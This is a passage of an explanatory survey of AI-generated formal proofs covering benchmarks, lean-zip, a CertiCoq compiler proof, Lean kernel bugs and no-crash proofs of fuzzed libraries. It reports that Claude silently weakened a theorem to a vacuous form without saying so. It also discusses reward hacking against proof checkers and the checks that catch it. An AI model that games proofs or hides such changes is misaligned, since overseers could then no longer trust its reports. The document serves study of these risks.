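In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) compared the two approaches on a larger program. Their agent had 30 minutes to write an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, a family of processors, without human help after receiving the requirements. It first wrote a plan listing the properties to prove. The instruction JALR, for example, jumps to an address computed from one register and stores a return address in another. The agent's specification gives both addresses and requires all other registers and the memory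 to stay unchanged. This catches the easy mistake of storing the return address before computing the jump address, which makes the program jump to the wrong place if both registers are the same.

With Rocq, the agent finished in time and produced 1,859 lines of verified code, which a tool translated into 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter passed all 265 tests and didn't crash in 12 hours of fuzzing. With Dafny, the agent didn't finish the verification in 30 minutes. Fang and Xiong attribute this to the solver's uninformative timeouts, but one run with each language on one project is weak evidence.

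Other comparisons gave mixed results. In the 2025 benchmark mentioned earlier, models succeeded far more often in Dafny than in Lean. In a 2026 test on real software, described below, Claude Opus 4.8 did about equally well with Lean and with two solver-based verifiers. One of these, Velvet, is a Dafny-style verifier built inside Lean, so the approaches are converging. Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, reports that Velvet used to be about three times slower than Dafny and is now faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

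### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

A model that tries to write a long proof in one go usually fails. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, to break the theorem up first. One of their examples is a program that finds the only number that appears once in a list where every other number appears twice. The theorem that this program is correct splits into two lemmas:

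- Filtering the list for the unique number leaves one item.
- Filtering it for any other number in the list leaves two.

The model must also prove that the lemmas imply the theorem, and Lean checks this proof before work on the lemmas begins. A false lemma, such as one claiming that an empty list has a positive length, can pass this check because it implies any theorem, but it can't be proved. The system therefore tests each lemma on random inputs and discards the whole set of lemmas if it finds a counterexample. At least one lemma failed this test in 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark.

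The system scores each surviving split by how much simpler its lemmas are than the theorem, based on the number of logical and program operators in each. The theorem in the example has 18 operators, and the lemmas have 7 and 8. The score is roughly 1 − 8/18, or 0.56, with a small deduction for the second lemma. The system keeps splitting the most complex remaining statement, then tries to prove the remaining lemmas, with up to 128 rounds of repair.

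On Verina, a benchmark of 189 introductory exercises, Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of the theorems when it had to write whole proofs. When GPT-5.2 Pro first split the theorems into lemmas, Gemini 3 Flash proved enough lemmas to complete 54.4%. The specially trained model did both the splitting and the proving, and completed 68.8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from splitting, although the versions that split theorems also used much more computation.

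### Why repeated attempts help

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The failed attempts use only computing time, because a sound checker rejects them without anyone having to read them.

An unsound checker would make accepted proofs less trustworthy. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts. If 5% of all attempts are good, about 84% of the accepted ones are good, but if only one in a thousand is good, that share falls to about 9%. The flaw therefore matters most on the hardest tasks, where good attempts are rarest. Rewarding a model for accepted proofs during training makes the problem worse, because the model can learn to exploit the flaw. In *Why Lean?*, De Moura (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these backdoors".

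The calculation also assumes that every task has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. A 5% average could instead mean that the model always solves 5% of tasks and never solves the rest, in which case 60 attempts per task would solve no more tasks than one attempt. Goedel-Code-Prover falls between these extremes. It solved 29.1% of Verina with one run per task, 46.0% with ten and 68.8% with 32. If every task had the same independent 29.1% chance, ten runs would have solved 97% of tasks and 32 would have solved practically all of them.

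Some theorems also can't be proved with more attempts because they are false. Either the program is wrong or the specification is impossible to meet. Random testing found counterexamples to 47 of the 427 theorems in the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used.

Attempts within a repair loop aren't independent, since each starts from the one before. This helps when the errors point to the problem, but if the program has an awkward structure, the model can use up its whole budget on small repairs.

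### Planning the program with its proof

An agent that writes the fold version of the maximum program first won't discover that it needs the stronger lemma until its proof fails. It must then find the lemma or start again with a different program. Edsger Dijkstra argued in the 1970s that people should develop a program and its proof together, and P3 applies this advice to language models.

Before writing any code, the model sketches several plans. Each plan specifies how the program divides the work, what fact connects the intermediate results to the postcondition, what form the induction takes and which lemmas the proof needs. The model picks the plan that seems likely to give the easiest proof and uses it to write both the program and the proof. If it then needs a lemma or an algorithm that the plan doesn't include, it goes back to planning.

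The easiest program to verify may be a poor one. For example, checking every item in a sorted list is easier to prove correct than binary search, but much slower. A specification that covers only the result allows both. Li and colleagues therefore added an instruction about the algorithm or its speed to every task in the existing benchmarks.

In tests with four models on three benchmarks, P3 did better than two alternatives: an agent that had Lean but no special instructions, and one told to write the program first and then prove it. P3 beat the better alternative in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points. A version that planned only the program did 3.3 to 8.3 points worse than P3, so planning the program doesn't explain the whole gain. However, each combination was run only once, and on the benchmark with 108 tasks, a difference of 4.6 points is five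 tasks.

The most striking example is deleting an item from a red-black tree, a search tree that keeps itself balanced. The program-first approach produced 6,344 lines for deletion in place and still had no proof. Rebuilding the tree without the item took 1,176 lines. P3 compared the two plans first, chose rebuilding and finished with 1,105 lines in about 34 minutes. Rebuilding a whole tree is normally much slower than deleting one item in place, so the easier proof probably came with a slower program.

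ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes writing a decompressor for the Zstandard format in Lean and having language models prove facts about its decoding tables. Each symbol, such as a letter, has several rows in the table, and each row can lead to a range of next states. In a table with 16 states, the rows for one symbol might lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. The models proved that, for every symbol in every table the program builds, these ranges cover each state exactly once, which goes beyond testing the three sample tables in the Zstandard standard. The models needed about 20 minutes, but they also had to rewrite the code that builds the tables, because its style made proofs difficult.

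### What the benchmarks test

Some benchmarks supply a correct program and test only whether a model can prove it correct, while others also require the model to write the program. Verina, CLEVER and AlgoVeri consist of exercises and textbook algorithms. *VeriContest* (2026) uses harder problems from programming contests. Lean4Commit0, which Li and colleagues built to test P3, is based on real software libraries. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ordinary programming, with 500 reported problems in real Python projects.

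| Benchmark | Tasks | The model writes | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 189 introductory exercises, Lean | Program and proof | 77.2% (GPT-5.5 with P3) |
| Verina | The same | Proof only | 68.8% (Goedel-Code-Prover) |
| CLEVER | 161 small problems, Lean | Proof only | 54.0% (Goedel-Code-Prover) |
| AlgoVeri | 77 classical algorithms, Lean | Program and proof | 48.1% (Claude Opus 4.7 with P3) |
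| AlgoVeri | The same | Proof only | 62.3% (Goedel-Code-Prover) |
| Lean4Commit0 | 108 libraries, Lean | Several functions and proofs | 22.2% (Claude Opus 4.7 with P3) |
| *VeriContest* | 1,006 contest problems, Verus | Proof only | 13.95% (GPT-5.5) |
| SWE-Proof | 500 real issues, three verifiers | A fix verified against a given specification | 94% to 95% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

These results probably understate what current models can do, because none of them comes from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The CLEVER score is hard to interpret because about half of the benchmark's specifications are arguably wrong.

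*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes writing the programs for VeriContest as almost solved and proof generation as the bottleneck. In the proof-generation test, the model receives a correct program and specification and may add only annotations and lemmas. The benchmark's creators reported a score of 13.95% for GPT-5.5, which later systems may already have exceeded.

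The score on Lean4Commit0 is low partly because each task is a whole library, with about five functions and five theorems on average, and the agent must complete all of them. An agent with an independent 74% chance of completing each of five theorems would complete all five only 22% of the time. But many of the theorems are also hard because they connect several functions. For example, one theorem in a library that manages settings requires a proof that covers storing and looking up values together. It states that if a program sets the same option at a lower and then a higher priority level, looking it up returns the higher-priority value.

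SWE-Proof measures what a specification adds to ordinary programming. In one issue, for example, a plotting library cuts off part of a histogram, and the specification requires the plot's bounds to be the tightest box around all the points. Without specifications, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fixes that passed hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. Language-model auditors then looked for inputs on which these fixes failed and the projects' own fixes worked, and found some for almost a third of the passing fixes (134 of 425). A few of these differences may be harmless, since a short bug report can allow more than one behaviour.

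When Claude received a correct formal specification, between 94.0% and 96.2% of its fixes passed the hidden tests, depending on the verifier. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but that information alone raised the rate only to 88.2%. When Claude had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 46% to 61% of these specifications passed an audit, and those that failed usually left out some of the required behaviour.

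In SWE-Proof, the agent proves correct a version of the fix written in the verifier's language, not the Python code itself. Language models judge whether the Python fix does the same thing. The proofs also assume that the functions the fix calls have certain properties, which the researchers tested but did not prove.

### lean-zip

zlib is a compression library that countless programs use. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert it to Lean in early 2026, with minimal human guidance and no tools built for the purpose. De Moura describes four steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core. It ran zlib's existing tests on this version and then proved theorems about it. The last step, which was still under way in February, was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the first.

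The main theorem is the one mentioned earlier, and it covers every compression level and all data smaller than 2^30 bytes, or 1 GiB:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size limit comes from the proof method, not from compression. To reason about a program in Lean, you normally have to show that it always finishes. A common way is to give it "fuel", a counter that drops at each step, and have it stop when the counter reaches zero. The program then clearly finishes, but the proof must also show that the fuel never runs out too early. Claude chose a bound that was enough to complete the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

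By June, slides from the Lean FRO showed a version without the fixed limit. The user chooses a maximum output size, and the theorem holds for all data up to that size. This condition is more natural because a decompressor needs a limit to stop a small malicious file from expanding until it fills the memory.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that lean-zip follows the zlib format. If the compressor and decompressor deviated from the standard in matching ways, the errors would cancel out and the theorem would still hold, but no other program could read the files. The evidence that lean-zip doesn't have such errors comes from zlib's tests. The theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip's compressor produced, whereas an attacker can send the decompressor any file.

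People had worked on similar proofs before lean-zip. Carlsson and Rönning (2022) worked on a related compressor in another proof assistant for their master's thesis, *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL*. The lean-zip project was new in that a general-purpose model did nearly all the work.

### A compiler proof in 96 hours

CertiCoq compiles Rocq programs to C. One of its steps names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let a = g(x) in let b = f(a) in b". Human experts had spent several months proving that an alternative to this step was correct. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 adapted their proof to the naming step. An earlier attempt to prove the naming step correct by hand had stopped because the proof was too complex and time was short.

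Claude first tried to complete the abandoned proof, about 1,200 lines long, but got stuck repeating similar failed attempts. Paraskevopoulou then had it start again with the experts' proof as a template. It finished in about 96 hours and produced 7,783 lines of Rocq, compared with 5,294 in the template.

The human role was to divide the work into phases, choose which case came next, explain how the two proofs correspond and review the results. Claude wrote the whole proof except for two commands near the end of one file, often working alone for hours. Its first version of the main theorem was too narrow to use in an induction because it didn't allow for arbitrary code after the translated part. The mistake was much like proving the fold program for only one starting value. Claude corrected the theorem after Paraskevopoulou pointed out the problem.

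The most worrying episode concerned programs that run forever. The template measures running time with fuel and requires a proof that if the original program runs out when given an amount f, the compiled program runs out when given some amount f′ ≥ f. This claim is false because the naming step can make programs run in fewer steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the original program and two after compilation. Claude removed the condition f′ ≥ f without reporting it and set f′ to zero, which made the statement vacuous because any program with no fuel runs out immediately. The change was noticed only during work on the final theorem. Claude correctly explained why the original claim fails, with a counterexample, but could not repair it, so the finished proof covers only programs that terminate.

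Claude spent much of the 96 hours on avoidable work. It couldn't see Rocq's open goals and had to recompile the file after every change. Fixing one error often introduced another, and Claude sometimes lost track of its progress when its context window filled up.

The comparison with several months of expert work favors Claude, because Claude reused a method that the experts had to invent. Paraskevopoulou also supervised intermittently while doing other work and didn't record the hours. Still, another project had similar results. According to the Lean FRO, Ilya Sergey and Claude took 27 working days to verify a safety checker for the programming language Move, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey came up with the new proof ideas, and Claude handled the routine cases and repairs.

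### When the code changes

A proof about one version of a program may fail for the next, even if both behave identically. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) made 458 changes to programs from Verina and used Lean to confirm that each new version was equivalent to the old one. They then checked whether the original proofs still worked. Some of these proofs came with Verina, and three specialised models wrote the others.

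| Change | Verina's proofs that survived | Models' proofs that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Name the result before returning it | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse an "if" condition and swap its branches | 67% | 88% to 100% |
| Swap two operands, as in a + b and b + a | 18% | 55% to 61% |
| Move one branch of an "if" into a new function | 18% | 20% to 25% |
| Move the whole program into a new function | 2% | 10% to 25% |

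The two columns cover different programs. On programs that had both kinds of proof, the models' proofs survived 16 to 20 percentage points more often overall.

Most proofs that failed after code was moved into a new function needed only a small fix. Nearly all of Verina's proofs begin by replacing the program's name with its definition. After the move, that definition is just a call to the new function, so the next step has nothing to simplify. Changing one name in the proof fixed 51 of 54 such failures in Verina's proofs and 58 of 85 in the models' proofs. However, the programs were short, and the models could prove only 14% to 16% of Verina in five attempts.

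Proofs that depend on SMT solvers have a similar weakness. De Moura notes that they can break when the solver is updated or someone rewrites a specification in an equivalent form.

When a proof breaks, a model can run the loop again. As ImperialViolet points out, a proof's contents hardly matter if the statement it proves is right, so proofs that take little effort to produce could spare people much of the work of keeping old ones maintainable. But in practice, changes often alter what a program does, like the small change to seL4 that broke many invariants. To repair that proof, a model would have had to find new invariants, which is much harder than changing a name.

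## What has to be trusted in the proof checker

People rarely read the proofs that models write, so confidence in those proofs depends on the software that checks them. Proof assistants keep the critical part of that software small, and in Lean this part is called the kernel. Authors mostly write Lean proofs with tactics, which are commands such as "use induction on this list" or "solve this arithmetic". A tactic may run a long and complicated search, but it has to produce a complete proof in Lean's basic logic, and the kernel checks every step of that proof.

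The kernel checks a proof by checking types. Lean treats a statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as a value of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function f that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If a is a proof of A, then f(a) is a proof of B. Before accepting f(a), the kernel must confirm that f expects a proof of A and that a is one. If it skipped the check on a, an author could put anything there and "prove" B even if B is false. A million-line proof is a larger expression of the same kind, and the kernel checks it with the same fixed rules.

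*Lean 4.34.0* (2026), part of the official Lean Language Reference, describes a fix to a tactic for integer arithmetic that sometimes produced faulty proofs. The kernel rejected those proofs, so the bug made some proofs fail but did not cause Lean to accept false theorems.

Several things still have to be right:

- **The logic.** Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who translated a close relative of Lean's logic into standard set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore also be a contradiction in this set theory.
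- **The kernel.** A programming error could make it accept a bad step. So could an error in the compiler that built it.
- **The axioms.** Any author can add an assumption, including a contradictory one.
- **The definitions in the theorem.** A proof that a program is "safe" is worthless if the definition of "safe" covers every program.
- **The build process.** Lean files can run arbitrary code while Lean compiles them.
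- **Unchecked calculations.** A proof may rely on the answer of a solver or a compiled program that nothing rechecks.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check the types of some arguments in one complicated kind of data-type definition. This made it possible to prove False, a statement that implies every other statement.

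Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The Lean developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic.

The bug posed little threat to existing proofs by honest authors. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code checks the same arguments, so an author could trigger the bug only by writing a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel. The bug was serious for proofs from untrusted authors because, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), it worked even against comparator, the strictest check the manual recommended. Anyone relying on such a proof had to check it again with corrected software.

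The disproof also got past nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel omitted but lacked a different one, and the disproof exploited both gaps. A fix for nanoda had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

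### Axioms, placeholders and replay

Lean normally shows check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* considers this enough when the proof's author is honest, and describes stricter checks for when the author may not be. But Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in Lean's compiled runtime code, outside the kernel, to make the marks appear beside a nonsensical proof.

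The easiest further check is to list the axioms a theorem uses. Ordinary proofs need at most three standard ones, such as the axiom of choice. The list also exposes missing proofs, because Lean records the placeholder "sorry" as an axiom. A theorem that contains "sorry" gets no check marks, but a theorem that relies on an unproved lemma elsewhere still gets them, and only the axiom list reveals the gap. Some authors openly add an axiom to assume a published result that is too hard to formalise. Rute (2025) reckons that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

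Listing axioms doesn't protect against a hostile build, because code that runs during the build can add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. A separate program can catch this by replaying the stored proofs, which means passing them through the kernel again.

A hostile build could also change what the theorem's statement means, since Lean lets authors redefine its notation. To guard against this, Comparator has the user write the statement in a trusted file and list the permitted axioms. It builds the author's proof in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and exports it. It then replays the proof outside the sandbox and confirms that the proved statement matches the user's. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems uses Comparator to check every submission.

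### Independent kernels

Replaying a proof through the same kernel repeats that kernel's mistakes. An independently written kernel helps if it has different ones. The faults that people and models found in Lean during the summer of 2026 show how much this varies:

| Fault | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| Hostile code interferes with a kernel running in the same process | Replay outside the build |
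| The kernel omits a type check on some arguments (the Collatz bug) | A current version of nanoda |
| The kernel's answer to a question depends on which questions came before | nanoda |
| A test returns "no" when it should reject the input | Probably lean4lean; nanoda had the same fault |
| A memory counter overflows | Any kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

Patrick Hulin found the first fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). OpenAI's internal models found the last three, which can be triggered only by deliberately constructed input. lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because it copies that kernel's handling of data types. Neither lean4lean nor nanoda would have caught every fault in the table.

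Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, doubts that independent checking is worthwhile. Isabelle follows a design by Robin Milner in which only the rules of inference can create an object of type "theorem", so it doesn't need to store proofs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson compares stored proofs to a spare car towed on a trailer, and writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem listed several newly discovered kernel bugs that nanoda catches. But people found these bugs by looking for them, so Paulson may still be right about proofs submitted as genuine.

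Paulson also complains that kernels like Lean's do too much. Isabelle builds complicated data types from simpler definitions outside the kernel, so a mistake in the code that builds them can't create a false theorem. The Collatz bug was in the part of Lean's kernel that handles such types.

A more direct remedy is to verify the kernel itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel written in Lean with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. If that set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of False. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. This departs from Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI should never write the checker, but people can judge con-leche by the theorem about it instead of by its code. The argument is partly circular because the official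 kernel checked that theorem's proof, but an invalid proof would have had to exploit a bug in the official kernel to pass.

Errors in Lean's compiler or runtime could still affect con-leche. Its companion, con-ron, is a translation into Rust with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. If both checkers accept a proof, a compiler bug is unlikely to be the reason, because Lean's compiler and Rust's would each need a bug that made the checker wrongly accept that proof.

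Since October, Lean has shipped with four external kernels, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and one command runs them all. con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. But de Moura writes that the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

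### What only a reader catches

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, proposes four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?

Software can answer all but the first of these questions, given enough computing power. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory. Compiling the proof took a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

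Someone has to read the code to answer the first question. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but someone who saw only that every kernel accepted it could easily assume so.

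A reader can skip a machine-checked proof but still has to check the definitions used in the theorem's statement. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, those definitions take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. The Xena Project's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully, and considers the success of the proof the strongest evidence that they are right. This makes sense for a classification, because a mistake in defining one of the listed groups would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. The argument is much weaker for software security, because a definition of memory safety that accidentally leaves out some kind of bad access makes the theorem easier to prove.

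In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formula in effect required primes p and q with (p + q) − n = 0, rather than p + q = n. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the formula for every even n from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true.

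Models can help with the reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a check of 26 Lean files behind an AI-written website. Six kernels accepted every file, but AI agents that compared the files with the site's text found 13 claims that went further than the proofs and needed correcting. But models miss errors in specifications, so a person still needs to read any statement that matters.

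### When a model writes the proof

The Lean manual classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", its term for code that goes out of its way to mislead users or exploit bugs. This precaution is sensible regardless of intent. An honest author is very unlikely to accidentally trigger a kernel bug that needs deliberately constructed input, but rewarding a model for accepted proofs can train it to look for one.

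AI agents seem to exploit bugs in the proof checker only rarely so far. By December, Breitner (2026, *Riemann con leche*) had seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, only publicity stunts made to look as if one had. The models that OpenAI used to test Lean show that AI is able to exploit such bugs. But a model under pressure to finish a proof has easier options, such as adding an axiom or weakening a statement, as Claude did in the CertiCoq proof. The quick checks handle these well. The axiom list exposes the added axiom, and if the user has fixed the final theorem in a trusted file, a weakened lemma may no longer be enough to prove it.

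### Proofs that depend on solvers

When an SMT solver reports that a formula always holds, Dafny and Verus normally accept the answer without a proof. Users therefore have to trust the solver, a large program built for speed, and the translator that turns their code into formulas.

A solver can reduce this trust by producing a certificate. For the echo routine, the solver has to show that no values satisfy i < n, n ≤ |p| and |p| ≤ i together. The certificate could be the chain i < n ≤ |p| ≤ i, which implies the impossible i < i. The solver may have to pick these three facts out of thousands, but a small program can check the chain.

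Lean's bv_decide tactic proves statements about fixed-width binary numbers by having an outside solver produce a certificate, which Lean then checks. To save time, Lean checks the certificate with compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. In versions up to 4.28, an extra entry in the axiom list marked such proofs. The Lean Language Reference calls this use of compiled code generally trustworthy but warns that external checkers could not recheck these proofs.

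Even a perfect certificate covers only the formula given to the solver. If the translator leaves out a condition, the solver correctly proves the wrong formula. In a proof assistant, an author can instead prove a theorem directly about a mathematical model of the programming language, and the kernel rejects any faulty step in the proof. A person then has to read that model along with the other definitions.

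For programmers checking their own work, the difference may matter little, since a solver bug would do harm only if it happened to hide a mistake in their code. It matters more when a model can make thousands of attempts and submit whatever passes, because a large solver and translator have more places for an exploitable bug than a small kernel does. Both kinds of tool also have simple ways to skip a proof, which a pipeline must block. In Dafny and Verus, the command "assume" works much like "sorry" in Lean, and one careless use can make a false postcondition provable.

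## Proofs that existing open-source programs cannot crash

Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, on proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Each proof had to pass the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, but it covers exactly what seL4 does in response to each call, whereas most of the new proofs establish only that a program doesn't crash.

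Most existing software has no formal specification, so Anthropic turned the libraries' fuzz tests into specifications.

### From fuzz test to theorem

A fuzzer can't run a library by itself, because a library is a collection of functions for other programs to call. Programmers therefore write a short test routine, called an entry point, that receives the fuzzer's bytes and passes them to the library. An entry point for the echo routine might look like this:

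```
test(data, size):
    if size < 2 then return
    n := the number in the first two bytes of data
    reply := echo(n, the remaining size − 2 bytes)
    if there is a reply then
        assert that its length is n
        free(reply)
```

The fuzzer calls this routine with millions of different inputs. The theorem covers all inputs up to a size limit:

For every input d with |d| < 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally when it runs on d.

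A normal exit means that the program finishes without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. An endless loop would therefore violate the theorem, although it wouldn't violate a Hoare triple. There are more than 2^500,000,000 inputs below the limit.

Fuzz tests have several advantages as specifications. Somebody who knew the library has already decided how untrusted data should reach it. The fuzzer's runs show that the test exercises the library, so the theorem is unlikely to be vacuous. The theorem's wording is also the same for every library, so a reviewer can study it once and then read only the entry points.

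Assertions can make the theorem much stronger. If a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that it got the original back, then proving that the assertion never fails proves a round-trip theorem like lean-zip's for every input below the limit. A test could also take two secret keys from its input, run a routine once with each and assert that the outputs match. Proving that this test cannot crash would prove noninterference within the same limit. But many fuzz tests contain no assertions about results, and for those the theorem shows only that the library does not crash.

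Any weakness in the test also weakens the theorem. For example, a programmer may have the entry point discard any input longer than a few kilobytes so that the fuzzer runs faster. The theorem still holds for a 10 MB input, but only because the library never receives it.

### Proving things about machine code

The theorems are about compiled RISC-V programs, so the proofs rely on a machine-code semantics, a mathematical model of what each processor instruction does. The compiler is not part of the trusted computing base, because the proof fails if the compiler adds a bug that violates the theorem. For OpenNET, the main advantage is that nobody has to rewrite existing code in a language designed for verification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) also reports machine-code verification of parts of the messaging protocol Signal.

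Machine code makes the proofs longer. The echo routine's copying loop might compile to the following instructions, with names in place of register numbers:

```
loop:  bgeu  i, n, done     # if i ≥ n, leave the loop
       add   t, p, i        # t := address of p[i]
       lbu   b, 0(t)        # read the byte at address t
       add   t, out, i      # t := address of out[i]
       sb    b, 0(t)        # write the byte to address t
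       addi  i, i, 1        # i := i + 1
       j     loop
```

The proof still needs the invariant from the original loop, but the invariant must now also list the areas of memory in use and state that they don't overlap. In the original program, out[i] := p[i] can change only the array out, whereas `sb` writes to whatever address is in t, even if that address is outside out. Suppose out has room for 16 bytes, and the next 8 bytes in memory hold the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the routine ends. Copying 24 bytes would replace the return address with bytes the sender chose, and the sender could then take over the program. Addresses also wrap around at 2^64 on a 64-bit processor, so the proof must show that the result of each address addition stays below 2^64.

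Invalid memory reads often don't crash the program, as with Heartbleed, so the specification has to exclude memory errors as well as crashes.

### When a proof attempt fails

If Claude tries to verify the unchecked echo routine, it gets stuck at `lbu` because it has to show that i < |p| but knows only that i < n. Code elsewhere in the program, such as the function that calls the routine, may already have checked that n ≤ |p|, in which case Claude can add this to its invariants and continue. If nothing checks n and some input causes a bad read, Claude patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version.

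The project found its hundreds of bugs this way. OpenNET reports that they include some logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

A language model can also look for bugs without trying to prove anything. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 once on each of roughly 7,000 OSS-Fuzz entry points. Each model caused at least a basic crash in 150 to 175 cases. The other 6,800 or so could still contain bugs that a single search missed. Newer models find much more, but a search that finds nothing still doesn't rule out a bug.

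A proof about a patched library doesn't protect anyone who runs the old version. The patch also needs review, since the theorem would still hold if Claude had changed libexpat to reject every file. The library's ordinary tests would catch that, but they might miss a patch that rejects a rare kind of valid file. Reading a patch is far less work than reading the proof.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of programs that Claude could not verify. It is also releasing previously unpublished trusted components and has invited others to check the results. The proofs for patched programs may have to wait, because attackers could find the bug by comparing a patched program with the original.

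### How large the proofs are

The project verified 239 entry points. Smith's total of 180 million lines therefore works out at about 750,000 lines of proof for each.

OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof has more than 20 lines for each line of C, as ImperialViolet notes, but a line of C often compiles to several instructions.

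The proofs also cover code outside the libraries that the fuzz tests were written for, because a theorem about a whole statically linked program has to cover the copy of every library the program contains. These include the C library, which prepares the program to run, manages its memory and handles its input and output.

The longer proof has to cover the allocator, the part of the C library that hands out memory. A parser that stores each value separately needs four blocks of memory for the text [1, 2, 3], one for the list and one for each number. The proof must show that each block is free when the allocator hands it out and doesn't overlap any other block in use. It must also show that the allocator's own records stay correct when the parser returns the blocks in any order. A proof about the C source could assume all this, but the longer proof establishes it, so a bug in the allocator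 can't undermine the result.

The programs can share some of this work because they all use a small C library called musl, as Leip (2026) mentions in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. If two programs contain the same allocator, one proof can cover both, provided it doesn't depend on where the allocator's code is in memory. The first program should therefore take the most work, and the later ones should mainly require proofs about their own code.

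### How much work went into them

The finished proofs are probably a small part of what Claude wrote. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the project's output at a billion lines of Rocq. If that figure includes abandoned attempts, less than a fifth of the text was kept. Even at ten tokens per line, a billion lines would be ten billion tokens, or about 40 million for each entry point. That excludes the text Claude had to read, and agents usually read much more than they write.

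This takes a lot of computation but very little expert labour, which was the main obstacle for earlier projects. It also changes which proofs are worth having. Experts writing proofs by hand had good reason to verify a program's source code and trust the compiler and the C library. A model can write the longer proof about the machine code, so people need to trust less software.

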